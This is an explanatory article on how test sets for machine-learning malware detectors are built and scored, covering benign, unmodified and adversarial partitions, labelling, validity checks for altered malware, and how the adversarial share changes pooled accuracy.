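# How test sets for malware classifiers are composed, with and without adversarial examples

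## Malware detectors, their errors and adversarial examples

Malware is software written to do harm, and a malware detector is a program that decides whether a file is malware or benign. Antivirus products long relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that an analyst extracts from a known malicious file. A signature takes work to write and matches only malware that somebody has already caught. Machine learning instead fits a classifier to a large collection of labelled files, and the classifier can then label files that no analyst has seen. Such files are the norm. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a finding that 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines were unique to one machine.

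Much of the research concerns Windows programs and static detection, which *Trident* (2026) defines as classifying a file without executing it. Dynamic detection instead runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does. This takes time and an elaborate set-up, and some malware can recognise the environment and hide its behaviour. Static detection avoids these problems, but attackers can manipulate static features more easily, so adversarial testing is especially important for static detectors.

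### What a static detector reads

Some static detectors use hand-built features, which are properties of a file that specialists choose in advance and a program measures. The most widely used feature set comes from EMBER, a series of public malware datasets that began in 2018. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of this feature set, which turns each Windows program into a feature vector, an ordered list of 2,568 numbers. Some of the numbers record the file's size and how often each byte value occurs in it. Others come from the headers (the tables that tell Windows how to load the program), the list of functions that the program imports, its digital signature and a search for 76 strings or string patterns. Another 88 track errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malware that has been compressed or modified after compilation often fails to parse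 cleanly. Joyce and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these features. In this kind of model, each new tree of simple tests corrects the errors of the trees before it, and the outputs of all the trees add up to one score.

Other detectors, such as the neural network MalConv, the standard example, read the raw bytes and learn their own features during training. Byte values are categories rather than quantities, so byte 66 is not "slightly more" than byte 65. The first layer therefore gives each byte value a position in a small vector space, and training adjusts those positions. Later layers scan the resulting sequence for informative patterns. These networks take in a fixed number of bytes, so they truncate longer files and pad shorter ones (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial EXEmples*). *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 30 Windows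 detectors, including a version of MalConv that takes in 2,000,000 bytes and another network, BBDnn, that takes in only 102,400.

### From a score to a verdict

Both designs follow the same path from file to label, which Demetrio and colleagues write compactly. Let *z* be the file, φ(*z*) its feature vector and *f* the trained model. The model returns a score *f*(φ(*z*)), often read as the probability that the file is malware, and the detector flags the file if

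*f*(φ(*z*)) ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold.

Whoever deploys or tests the detector chooses its threshold after training. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* that the output can be calibrated to any desired false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign files that the detector flags. To do this, the tester runs the detector on benign files and places the threshold so that, say, 1% of them score above it. A lower threshold would catch more malware but raise more false alarms.

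*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the original EMBER model detected more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate (FPR) below 1%, but 92.99% on the same files at an FPR below 0.1%. A detection rate is therefore nearly meaningless without its FPR, and two detectors can be compared on this measure only at the same FPR.

Testers keep the FPR low because false alarms can drive users away. Raff and Nicholas argue that people who must repeatedly rescue legitimate programs from their antivirus product will stop using it, after which its accuracy no longer matters. They found no agreed limit, but most research that addresses the issue reaches an FPR between 0.1% and 1%. Commercial products work to a far stricter standard. Raff and Nicholas cite a test with fewer than 20 false positives in more than a million files, where an FPR of 1% would have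 meant over 10,000.

### The four basic rates

Joyce and colleagues tested their detector on 606,000 files, half of them benign and half malware. At an FPR of 1% it flagged 94.48% of the malware. Scaled down to 1,000 files of each kind, and rounded, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign files | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Unmodified malware | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |
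| All files | 955 | 1,045 | 2,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unmodified malware that the detector flags: 945 / 1,000 = 94.5%. Many papers use the names recall or detection rate.
- The false positive rate is 10 / 1,000 = 1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all files that receive the correct label: (945 + 990) / 2,000 = 96.75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malware: 945 / 955, or about 99%.

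TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table. Doubling the number of benign files would not change the TPR, or the FPR if the new files resembled the old ones. Accuracy and precision use both rows, so they depend on both the detector and the number of files of each kind that the tester collected.

Accuracy also gives a missed piece of malware the same weight as a false alarm. On 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, the looser of the original EMBER detector's two thresholds would flag about 982 malicious files and 10 benign ones, for an accuracy of 98.6%. The stricter threshold would flag about 930 malicious files and one benign one, for an accuracy of roughly 96.5%. The looser threshold is more accurate, but a company that scans millions of benign files a day might well prefer the stricter one.

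A test set of this size is also too small to evaluate a detector reliably at strict thresholds. With 1,000 benign files, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm, and a second would double the estimate. Joyce and colleagues likewise note that very low false positive rates call for large evaluation sets.

### Adversarial examples

The malware in the table has not been modified since it was collected. An adversarial example is a malware sample that someone has altered so that a detector will label it benign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classes this as an evasion attack. Evasion attacks alter the files that an already trained model has to classify, whereas poisoning attacks interfere with the training, for example by corrupting the training data.

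Adversarial examples became prominent through image recognition, and the usual formal definition still reflects that origin. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) defines them as follows. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input *x* so that the classifier labels *x′* = *x* + δ differently from *x*, while the distance between the two stays below some bound ε. The bound keeps changes to a picture invisible to a human viewer, but for a program invisibility matters less than function. Nearly any small change to a pixel gives another valid picture, whereas changing one byte of a program's code can stop it from running. An adversarial example of malware also has to keep the malicious behaviour of the original.

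A second difference is whether an altered file must evade the detector to count as an adversarial example. Under the formula above, it must. Ponte and colleagues use the term more broadly. They save every altered file, whether or not it evaded the detector they optimised it against, and test it on the other detectors too. The broader definition is safer for building test sets. If a tester keeps only the files that evaded the attacked detector, that detector will necessarily detect none of them, and the result won't show how often the attack failed.

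Malware that is merely hard to detect fits neither definition. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged when the files first appeared. Joyce and colleagues call these files evasive, and many of the people who wrote the malware no doubt tried to avoid detection. But the researchers collected the files as they were, so they belong with the unmodified malware in a test set.

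### Altered files and altered feature vectors

Some attacks change only the feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a file to the model, and leave the file itself unmodified. An attacker who knows how the model responds to its features can calculate which numbers to change, and by how much, to bring the score below the threshold. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish these feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks, which change the actual program.

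The gap between the two comes from the mapping φ from files to vectors, which generally cannot be inverted for software. Different files can share one vector, and many vectors correspond to no file. Pierazzi and colleagues treat this inverse feature-mapping problem as the main obstacle to turning a feature-space attack into a real one. Changing one feature can also change others. Adding an imported function to a program, for example, changes its strings, byte counts and possibly its size, whether or not those changes help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features that result from these unwanted changes side-effect features.

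Park and Yener conclude that, in practice, a working evasive file poses an immediate threat but an adversarial feature vector does not. Feature-space results can exaggerate the danger, because the attacker may reach vectors that no working malware could produce, but they do not always do so. Feature-space studies often cap the size of the change, and Pierazzi and colleagues show that such a cap means less for real programs, which an attacker may alter heavily as long as they still work. Testers can check by experiment that an altered program still works, but they generally cannot prove it. A detection rate on altered vectors therefore measures something different from one on altered files, and a test set that mixes the two is hard to interpret. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware, and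 many of those altered only feature vectors.

### The attacker's knowledge and budget

The number of adversarial examples that get past a detector depends on what the tester allows the attacker to know. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and serves as the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the detector but may be able to submit files and see the resulting scores or labels. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between and might, for instance, know the features but not the model's parameters. Park and Yener warn that the term "grey-box" covers such a wide range that each study must define it.

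The attack budget similarly limits effort, and may cap the number of changed or inserted bytes, the number of queries to the detector, or both. Ponte and colleagues allowed at most 500 queries per attack and measured the size of each alteration in bytes, from small edits to insertions of megabytes. They recorded the share of adversarial examples that a detector still flagged as the byte budget grew, and summarized that curve as a robustness score between 0 and 1.

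Their results show that a detector can score well on a clean test set, one with only benign files and unmodified malware, and still have low robustness. The EMBER decision trees and MalConv both had an F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, of 0.99 on the clean set, but the decision trees scored 0.80 on robustness and MalConv scored 0.18. A third detector, which treats programs as greyscale images, scored 0.97 on the clean set and 0.01 on robustness.

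The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data, correctly labelled as malware. According to Vassilev and colleagues, stronger attacks in training yield a more resilient model, but the model usually loses some accuracy on clean data. An evaluation of adversarial training therefore has to cover both clean files and adversarial examples, and a single score for a test set that mixes them can hide this trade-off.

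In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues compared two machine-learning detectors with four commercial antivirus products. They could not use raw accuracy alone because the products' makers had trained them on different and mostly secret data. They proposed measuring each detector's accuracy on a set of known files, then altering the files and measuring how much the accuracy changed. A detector that was perfectly accurate on the original files would still count as brittle if its verdicts changed after the alteration.

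A pooled test set scores benign files, unmodified malware and adversarial examples together, which adds a third row to the table above. The first two rows stay the same, and so do the TPR and FPR calculated from them. The accuracy changes by an amount that depends partly on how many adversarial examples the tester chose to add, so the new figure reflects that choice as well as the detector's performance.

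## What goes into the benign, malware and adversarial partitions

A pooled test set is partitioned into benign files, unmodified malware and adversarial examples. Testers gather the first two from existing collections, but someone has to make the adversarial examples. Decisions about how to select and make these files can raise or lower a detector's score even if the detector stays the same.

### Where the files come from

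Many test sets start from VirusTotal, an online service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products and keeps their verdicts. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected files first submitted during the 64 weeks between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. For each week, they randomly drew a fixed number of files in each of six formats, with equal numbers of benign and malicious files. The weekly quota was 30,000 for 32-bit Windows programs but only 500 for Linux programs, the rarest format in their collection. Files from the last 12 weeks form the test set, so all the test files were first submitted after the training files.

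The benign files and the malware therefore share a source and a time span, so a detector cannot separate them merely by where or when they were collected. This is harder to achieve with an archive such as VirusShare, which offers more than 41 million malware files but no benign ones, so its users have to find benign files elsewhere. Joyce and colleagues cannot legally distribute benign programs, so they publish feature vectors, labels and file hashes, plus code for downloading the files from VirusTotal. The vectors are enough to run a feature-based detector on a clean test set, but a tester who wants to alter real programs needs the files themselves.

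Someone chose to submit each benign file on VirusTotal, so these files are not a random sample of the software on people's computers. A detector's false positive rate on them may differ from its rate in an ordinary office.

The source of the malware can matter even more. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, by David Košťál and Martin Jureček, starts from RawMal-TF, a public collection of malware from three online archives. One part is sorted by family (a group of closely related programs) and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware. A detector trained on the 2018 EMBER data flagged 42.1% of the family-sorted malware and 73.4% of the type-sorted malware. Košťál and Jureček took the threshold from figures for an earlier EMBER model and did not recheck its false positive rate, but they used the same threshold for both parts, so the gap of 31 percentage points comes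 from the malware alone.

### Labels from antivirus engines

Analysts cannot examine millions of files by hand, so dataset builders usually count how many antivirus engines flag each one. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five engines flagged it, and benign if none did. They discarded everything in between. They also required that the five engines have no known relationship, because agreement between engines is weak evidence when one company licenses another's engine or shares data with it.

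The number of antivirus engines that must flag a file for it to count as malware varies between datasets. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on Android malware detectors with two datasets. Both count an app as benign if no engine flags it, but one requires at least five detections for malware and the other at least 11. An app with seven detections is therefore malware in the first dataset and has no label in the second. A higher cut-off reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also selects for malware that is easy to recognise. The discarded files probably include many of the hardest ones, so a score on the remaining files is likely to overstate a detector's performance.

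Labels also need to be checked again later, because engines often miss new malware until they are updated. Joyce and colleagues rechecked each file's results at least 90 days after its first submission, and made sure that every apparently benign file had a new scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The files in their challenge set were labelled malicious only at a later scan. If the researchers had labelled files on the first day, they would have put these in the benign partition and counted any detection of them as a false positive. Malware that every engine still misses at the later scan ends up among the benign files, and the engine count doesn't show how much there is.

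### Duplicates and large families

If 200 of 1,000 malware files are copies of one program, the classifier's verdict on that program changes the TPR by 20 percentage points. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes. In the type-sorted part of RawMal-TF, Košťál and Jureček found only 34,327 distinct files among 40,919 readable Windows programs, because some files were in several folders.

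Near-duplicates are harder to detect, because changing one byte of a file completely changes its ordinary hash. Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a type of hash that gives similar files similar values. They rejected a file if its TLSH distance from any file already chosen for that week was 30 or less. An earlier evaluation found that this cut-off wrongly matches unrelated files 0.00181% of the time. They compared files only within the same week, so two near-identical files from different weeks can both enter the dataset.

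Malware families remain uneven in size after near-duplicates are removed. EMBER2024 has 6,787 identified malware families, but 12 of them account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets. A detector that detects those 12 well can reach a high TPR while failing on hundreds of small families. A tester can limit this by capping the number of files per family or reporting the TPR for each family.

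### Choosing seeds and attacks

An attack starts from unmodified samples, called seed malware, and the choice of seeds affects how many altered files get past the detector. Košťál and Jureček ran the same five attack programs on both parts of RawMal-TF, one sorted by malware family and the other by type. Among the seeds their EMBER detector flagged before the attack, 98.4% of the family-sorted files and 92.2% of the type-sorted files went unflagged afterwards. In the type-sorted part, the attacks lowered the score least for the seeds that started with the highest scores. Picking seeds with scores just above the detection threshold will therefore tend to make the detector look weaker.

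Some testers also restrict the seeds to malware that the detector had already flagged. Scano and colleagues did this with 100 apps in each of their settings, while Košťál and Jureček used every seed they could, whether or not the detector had flagged it.

Whoever builds the adversarial partition also chooses its mix of attacks. In the Košťál and Jureček dataset, the program Pesidious made 47.5% of the altered files in the family-sorted part but 24.1% in the type-sorted part. Its developers had tuned it against a different classifier from EMBER. If one attack supplies half of the adversarial partition, the average over the partition mostly reflects that attack, and a detector that resists it will score well.

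### Replacing the seeds or adding to them

The tester can put the altered files in the test set in place of their seeds or alongside them. In the earlier example, the detector passed 990 of 1,000 benign files and flagged 945 of 1,000 malware files. Suppose the tester alters all 1,000 malware files and the detector flags 400 of the altered versions.

| | Altered files replace seeds | Altered files added to seeds |
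|---|---:|---:|
| Benign files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unmodified malware | 0 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct verdicts | 1,390 | 2,335 |
| Accuracy | 69.5% | 77.8% |

Both columns use the same detector, seeds and attack. Adding the altered files gives higher accuracy than replacing the originals because the easier, unmodified files stay in the count. It also raises malware from half of the test set to two thirds, and each malicious program now appears twice. A detector that missed the original will often miss the altered version too, so the set provides less independent evidence than 3,000 unrelated files would. Replacing the originals keeps the two classes equal in size, but the tester can no longer calculate the TPR on unmodified malware from that test set and has to report it separately.

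Replacement raises a further problem when the attack produces no file. Scano and colleagues ran the published code of the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues on 100 malicious apps. Because of a software incompatibility, it built only four altered apps against Drebin, a detector that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. Leaving out the failures would shrink the malware class to four files, while putting the originals back would give four altered apps and 96 unaltered ones. Putting them back is closer to real conditions, since an attacker whose tool fails can still release the original. These failures came from a fault in the code, though, and after a repair the attack built all 100 apps.

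### Keeping the failed attempts

An attack can also produce a file that the detector still flags. Košťál and Jureček kept such files. Their dataset has 44,347 family-sorted and 33,596 type-sorted files, 77,943 in all, and adding up their counts for the two parts gives this table of EMBER's verdicts before and after alteration:

| | Not flagged after | Flagged after | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed flagged before | 41,680 | 2,274 | 43,954 |
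| Seed not flagged before | 30,770 | 3,219 | 33,989 |
| All files | 72,450 | 5,493 | 77,943 |

EMBER's detection rate on these files depends on which of them the tester keeps. It is 0% on the 41,680 successful evasions, 5.2% on all the files whose seeds EMBER had flagged, and 7.0% on the whole dataset. The attacks can't be credited with all of the 93% of files that evade EMBER in the whole dataset, because EMBER had already missed the seeds of 42% of those evading files.

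The opposite happened with the 3,219 files in the lower middle cell, where EMBER missed the original and flagged the altered version. Pesidious made nearly all of them. A tester should keep these apparent mistakes, because attackers without access to the detector will make them too, and removing them would make the attack look more reliable than it was.

### Counting several variants of one seed

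One seed can yield many altered files, because different attacks, or repeated runs of the same attack, can change it in different ways. Košťál and Jureček ran their five programs in six configurations and ended up with 106,394 candidates for the family-sorted part and 96,966 for the type-sorted part, between two and three per file in the final dataset. They kept at most one candidate per seed, choosing the one with the lowest EMBER score and preferring files that had grown by no more than half.

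Had they kept every candidate, the seeds that are easiest to alter would have counted most, simply because more attacks succeed in producing a file from them. The candidates are also not independent. Variants of one seed share most of their content, so a detector tends to treat them alike. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples of this kind. If *n* files come in groups of *m* variants per seed, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two variants of the same seed, the files carry about as much information as

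*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent files. With 100 seeds, ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 files are worth about 182. An error margin calculated as if there were 1,000 independent files would be less than half as wide as it should be.

Keeping only the best variant of each seed avoids this problem but changes what the evasion rate measures. Suppose each variant has a 30% chance of evading the detector. If those chances were independent, at least one of three variants would evade it 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. In practice variants tend to succeed or fail together, so the figure would be between 30% and 66%. The evasion rates in the Košťál and Jureček dataset therefore apply to an attacker who tries several tools, checks EMBER's score for each result and releases the best one. Another detector might have been more vulnerable to one of the discarded variants, which matters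 when testers reuse one set against many detectors.

A tester who wants to use all the variants can average the verdicts within each seed and then average over seeds. This gives each seed the same weight, and the number of seeds is a fairer measure of the sample size than the number of variants.

Adversarial partitions also need a check for duplicates. In their final validation, Košťál and Jureček found 2,475 duplicate files, which arose because Pesidious had sometimes returned the same altered file for different seeds, and another 502 files that were unchanged seeds. They replaced these with other candidates. An unchanged seed is not an adversarial example, and a test set that included it would count the same malware twice.

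### When an altered file is valid

A distinct, altered file that evades the detector may still be useless to an attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that a real attack must satisfy. Let *z* be the seed and *T* a sequence of changes, so that *T*(*z*) is the altered file.

- The attacker has to build *T* from available transformations, meaning changes that someone can actually make to a program.
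- The changes have to preserve the program's semantics, or what it does. For every test τ in a chosen suite, the original and the altered file must behave the same: ⟦*T*(*z*)⟧^τ = ⟦*z*⟧^τ.
- The result has to be plausible to someone who inspects it. Each plausibility check π returns 1 for pass or 0 for fail, and the file needs π(*T*(*z*)) = 1 on all of them.
- The result has to be robust to preprocessing. For every cleaning step *A* that the defender might run before classification, *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*).

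Pierazzi and colleagues published an extended version of the paper in 2025, with Jacopo Cortellazzi as first author. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, use a shorter version of the same standard. They call an adversarial example realizable if it keeps its malicious function, survives preprocessing and is plausible in practice.

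The definition lets the tester choose the tests, plausibility checks and cleaning steps, so two studies that both report valid examples may have judged validity by very different standards.

Some attacks add code that never runs, which a defender could remove with program analysis during preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues consider an attack stronger if it does not rely on such fragile features, since these are usually the first to change when developers improve a model. Their equation is stricter than a test set needs, because preprocessing may change an altered file slightly without removing whatever fooled the detector. A tester can instead preprocess all three partitions and score the resulting files.

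Plausibility is the hardest constraint to quantify, and file size often serves as a rough substitute. One program that Košťál and Jureček used turned some seeds into files of more than a gigabyte, which VirusTotal rejected. Another made the type-sorted files grow by more than 1,000% on average. Košťál and Jureček capped file size at 25 MB but preferred moderate growth only where a moderately sized file could also evade EMBER. Some of their files are therefore much larger than the originals, and a tester with a stricter view of plausibility would have to filter them out.

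### Checking that altered malware still works

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a 2021 survey, separates three requirements for preserving a malicious program's behaviour. The modified file must keep its format, still run and still do harm. Ransomware that opens normally but no longer encrypts anything would meet the first two requirements but be worthless to its author. The survey counts a modified file as working if it behaves much like the original when both run in the same sandbox, an isolated environment for observing programs.

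Scano and colleagues show how much the result depends on the strictness of the test. They first checked only whether an altered app could be rebuilt and installed. They then ran 50 randomly chosen altered apps per attack, each alongside its original for four minutes on a real phone, and looked for fatal errors. Finally, they compared which security-relevant system functions the original and altered apps called. The table gives results for their own attack, DroidBreaker, and for three older attacks, including ADE and AdvDroidZero.

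| Attack | Installed | No fatal error | Same monitored calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 |
| ADE | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66/100 | 42/50 | 28/50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 |

After the first repair, every app from the Pierazzi attack could be installed but none of the tested ones could run, so a study that checked only installation would have reported a perfect result. The figure of 32 for the twice-repaired version is uncertain because Scano and colleagues give 38 elsewhere in their paper, but both are far below the 50 that ran without a fatal error.

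Scano and colleagues designed both the test and the attack that does best on it, so a check by other researchers would be useful. The test can also wrongly fail or pass an app. Of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed, two also broke when the researchers took them apart and reassembled them with no changes, and the other two failed because the monitoring tool could not reconstruct the calls. Malware that waits an hour before acting could pass even if the attack had broken it, because the test lasts only four minutes.

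Other studies have found smaller but noticeable losses. *Tarallo* (2025), which covers detectors that watch a program's behaviour, compares five sandbox runs of each original with five of its altered version and reports that 89% of the altered programs kept their function. In an early study of automated attacks, *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues assumed that their changes were safe by design, but when they ran ten evasive files, two did not work properly. They suspected that the editing tool could not handle malware that deliberately violates the file format, and suggested starting only from seeds that parse correctly.

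Testing each type of change takes far fewer runs than testing every altered file. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, found that checking a file's syntax was not enough. Before the attack, they applied each type of change to a set of benign programs and compared the programs' behaviour in a sandbox before and after the change. But benign programs probably follow the format more closely than malware does, and changes that are harmless individually may do damage when combined, so a sample of the finished files still needs testing.

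### Discarding invalid files or preventing them

If some altered files turn out to be broken, the tester has to decide how to count them. The AdvDroidZero attack evaded the Drebin detector with 84% of the apps in one of the two datasets that Scano and colleagues used. They estimated the real success rate at 48% by counting apps that no longer worked as failed attacks. If they had also dropped the broken apps from the total, the rate would have stayed at 84%, because their estimate assumes that broken and working apps evade the detector equally often. Nobody knows whether that is true. A heavily altered app may be more likely both to evade the detector and to crash, in which case the true rate would be below 48%. The best solution is to test every evasive file, though this is slow.

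Heavy filtering can also change the malware partition. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) compared VirusTotal's behaviour reports for original and altered files, kept 6,037 working samples, and excluded more than 90% of its original collection as non-functional. The remaining samples may not resemble the excluded ones, so a fair comparison would set a detector's result on the altered files against its TPR on the unmodified versions of the same 6,037 samples, not on the full collection.

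Counting broken files as failures can underestimate the attacker. An attack that ignores validity often produces an invalid file even when a valid one would also have evaded the detector, and filtering discards the invalid file without searching for the valid one. On one set of loan data, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.7 valid evasions when the attack's output was filtered afterwards, and 2,832.3 when the attack had to obey the rules of the data and leave fields that a borrower cannot change as they were.

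A tester can keep adversarial malware valid during the attack by allowing only changes they have already checked, or by testing candidate files as the attack proceeds. If the tester allows only a few very safe changes, every file will be valid, but the detector will face a weaker attacker than it would in practice.

### Packed malware, challenge files and broken files

Packing a program means compressing or encrypting it and adding a short routine that restores it when it runs. A static detector then analyzes mostly the packed data and that routine. Joyce and colleagues could name the packing tool for 99,235 files in EMBER2024, about 6% of the malware. They took the names from the engines' reports, so the true share of packed malware may be higher.

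Packed malware counts as unmodified if its author packed it before it was collected, even to avoid detection, and as an adversarial example if the tester packed a seed to get it past a detector. The two files could in principle be identical, so the builder of the test set has to record where each file came from and what was done to it to assign it to the right partition. Scano and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding packed apps from their seeds, though their main reason was to reduce crashes unrelated to the attack. Their results therefore apply only to malware that was not packed to begin with.

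The 6,315 files in the EMBER2024 challenge set, which antivirus engines at first missed, also belong with the unmodified malware, preferably on a separate line. Nobody made them to evade the specific detector being tested, and testers have no earlier version of each file to compare it with, so they cannot tell how much of the evasion is due to an alteration. The files come from all 64 weeks of the collection period. Joyce and colleagues kept them, and any near-duplicates from the same week, out of the training and test sets.

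To measure how difficult these files are, Joyce and colleagues combined them with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set. The detector's ROC AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malware file a higher score than a randomly chosen benign file, fell from 0.9969 on the ordinary test set to 0.9542 on the combined set. It therefore ranked 4.6% of such pairs wrongly, up from 0.3%.

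The other measure, PR AUC, summarises precision across all levels of TPR. It fell much further, from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Joyce and colleagues consider PR AUC the better measure when malware is rare. But part of this fall comes from the composition of the test set. Malware made up half of the ordinary set and only 2% of the new one, and precision drops when there are fewer malicious files among the same number of benign ones.

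Another of their experiments helps separate the two effects. They combined 2,709 malware files from 75 families absent from the training data with the same benign files. Malware was even rarer in this set, at 0.9%, but the PR AUC was 0.8992. The challenge files are thus much harder for the detector than files from new families, and class balance cannot explain the difference.

The last difficult case is an altered file that no longer runs. A static detector still scores the file because it never executes it, and a benign verdict counts as a miss. That verdict is arguably correct, since a program that cannot start cannot do any damage. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) excludes such files by requiring the altered file to remain executable and keep its malicious payload. It counts an alteration as successful only if the detector flagged the original and classifies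 the altered version as benign.

Košťál and Jureček did not test whether their 77,943 files still work. They relied on attack programs that are meant to preserve function, but acknowledged that these sometimes produce faulty files. A tester who uses the dataset should therefore run at least a random sample of the files in a sandbox and report how many work. By the *Co-Evolution* definition, at most 41,680 of the files are successful adversarial examples against EMBER, and fewer if any of those are broken.

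## How the share of adversarial examples changes accuracy and rankings

A tester who knows how a detector performs on clean files and on adversarial examples can calculate its accuracy on any mixture of the two. Let *C* be the clean accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on benign files and unmodified malware together, and let *R* be the detection rate on the adversarial examples. If the test set holds *n* clean files and *k* adversarial examples, the detector gets *Cn* + *Rk* files right. Dividing by the total, and writing *a* = *k* / (*n* + *k*) for the adversarial share, gives the pooled accuracy:

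*A* = (1 − *a*)*C* + *aR*.

In the earlier example, each partition had 1,000 files, and the detector had a clean accuracy of 96.75% and a detection rate of 40% on the altered files. The share of altered files, *a*, is one third, so the pooled accuracy is 77.8%. If the tester made 4,000 altered files of the same difficulty instead of 1,000, *a* would be two thirds and the pooled accuracy would fall to 58.9%, even though the detector was the same.

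Pooled accuracy plotted against *a* is a straight line from *C* to *R*. For most detectors the line slopes downwards, because adversarial examples are harder to classify than clean files. It can slope upwards for a detector that flags far too many files as malware, because every adversarial example is malware and the detector will be right about most of them.

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) use the same formula for image classifiers and call the result the correct classification rate. They object that most papers on attacks and defences assume an adversarial share of either 0% or 100%.

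Testers can easily give a test set any share of adversarial examples. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* offers 77,943 ready-made altered files. Adding all of them to the 606,000 files of the EMBER2024 test set would give a share of 11%, while adding them to a clean set of 10,000 files would give 89%.

### A comparison of four defences at McAfee

An older experiment shows how much this choice can matter. In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked a neural network that the antivirus company McAfee had trained on millions of samples, then compared four defenses. This dynamic detector used 491 features, each based on how often a program called a particular Windows function, in logs from four versions of Windows.

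The adversarial examples came from a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knew the 491 features but had neither the model nor its training data. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network on 57,170 files, altered malware to fool it, and tested the altered samples on McAfee's detector. The attack could add function calls but not remove any, a restriction intended to keep the malware working. Except for one program whose source code a researcher edited by hand, the attack changed feature vectors rather than files, so the usual doubts about feature-space attacks apply to the results.

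One of the four defences was adversarial training. The other three work in different ways.

- Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that the first one produces, which should make the model fit its training data less tightly.
- Feature squeezing simplifies the input and compares the model's output before and after. A large difference marks the input as adversarial.
- Dimensionality reduction compresses the 491 features into a few combined ones (19 in this case) and trains the detector on those, leaving the attacker fewer directions in which to push.

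For adversarial training, the researchers removed duplicates and assembled a test set of 5,090 benign files, 5,252 unmodified malware samples and 16,218 adversarial examples. The adversarial share is therefore 16,218 / 26,560, or 61%. They reported their results by partition:

| Detector | Benign files passed | Unmodified malware flagged | Adversarial examples flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 96.4% | 88.3% | 30.4% |
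| Adversarial training | 99.5% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Dimensionality reduction | 67.4% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 58.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 42.8% | 57.3% | 57.7% |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The paper's table gives 99.5% as the share of benign files that the adversarially trained detector classified as benign, but its text gives 99.8%. The 43.8% for feature squeezing describes malware but appears in the column for benign files, probably because it was entered one column too far to the right.

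Another discrepancy concerns the undefended detector. It flagged only 14.7% of the malware altered at a mild setting of the attack, which added two features, but 30.4% of the adversarial examples in the defence test, which came from a setting that allowed changes to four times as many features. A stronger attack should lower the detection rate. The removal of duplicates may have contributed, but Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

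### Accuracy with and without the adversarial partition

Huang and colleagues did not publish pooled accuracy, so the figures below are calculated from their rates and partition sizes. The calculations assume that every defence was tested on the same test set, which is not explicitly stated in the paper. The last row shows a hypothetical detector that flags every file.

| Detector | Clean files only (*a* = 0) | All three partitions (*a* = 61%) |
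|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| No defence | 92.3% | 54.5% |
| Dimensionality reduction | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 51.1% | 53.7% |
| Defensive distillation | 50.2% | 54.8% |
| Flag every file | 50.8% | 80.8% |

The undefended detector classifies about 9,544 of the 10,342 clean files correctly (5,090 × 0.964 + 5,252 × 0.883), an accuracy of 92.3%. It classifies about 4,930 of the 16,218 adversarial files correctly (16,218 × 0.304), so including them lowers its accuracy to 54.5% (14,475 / 26,560).

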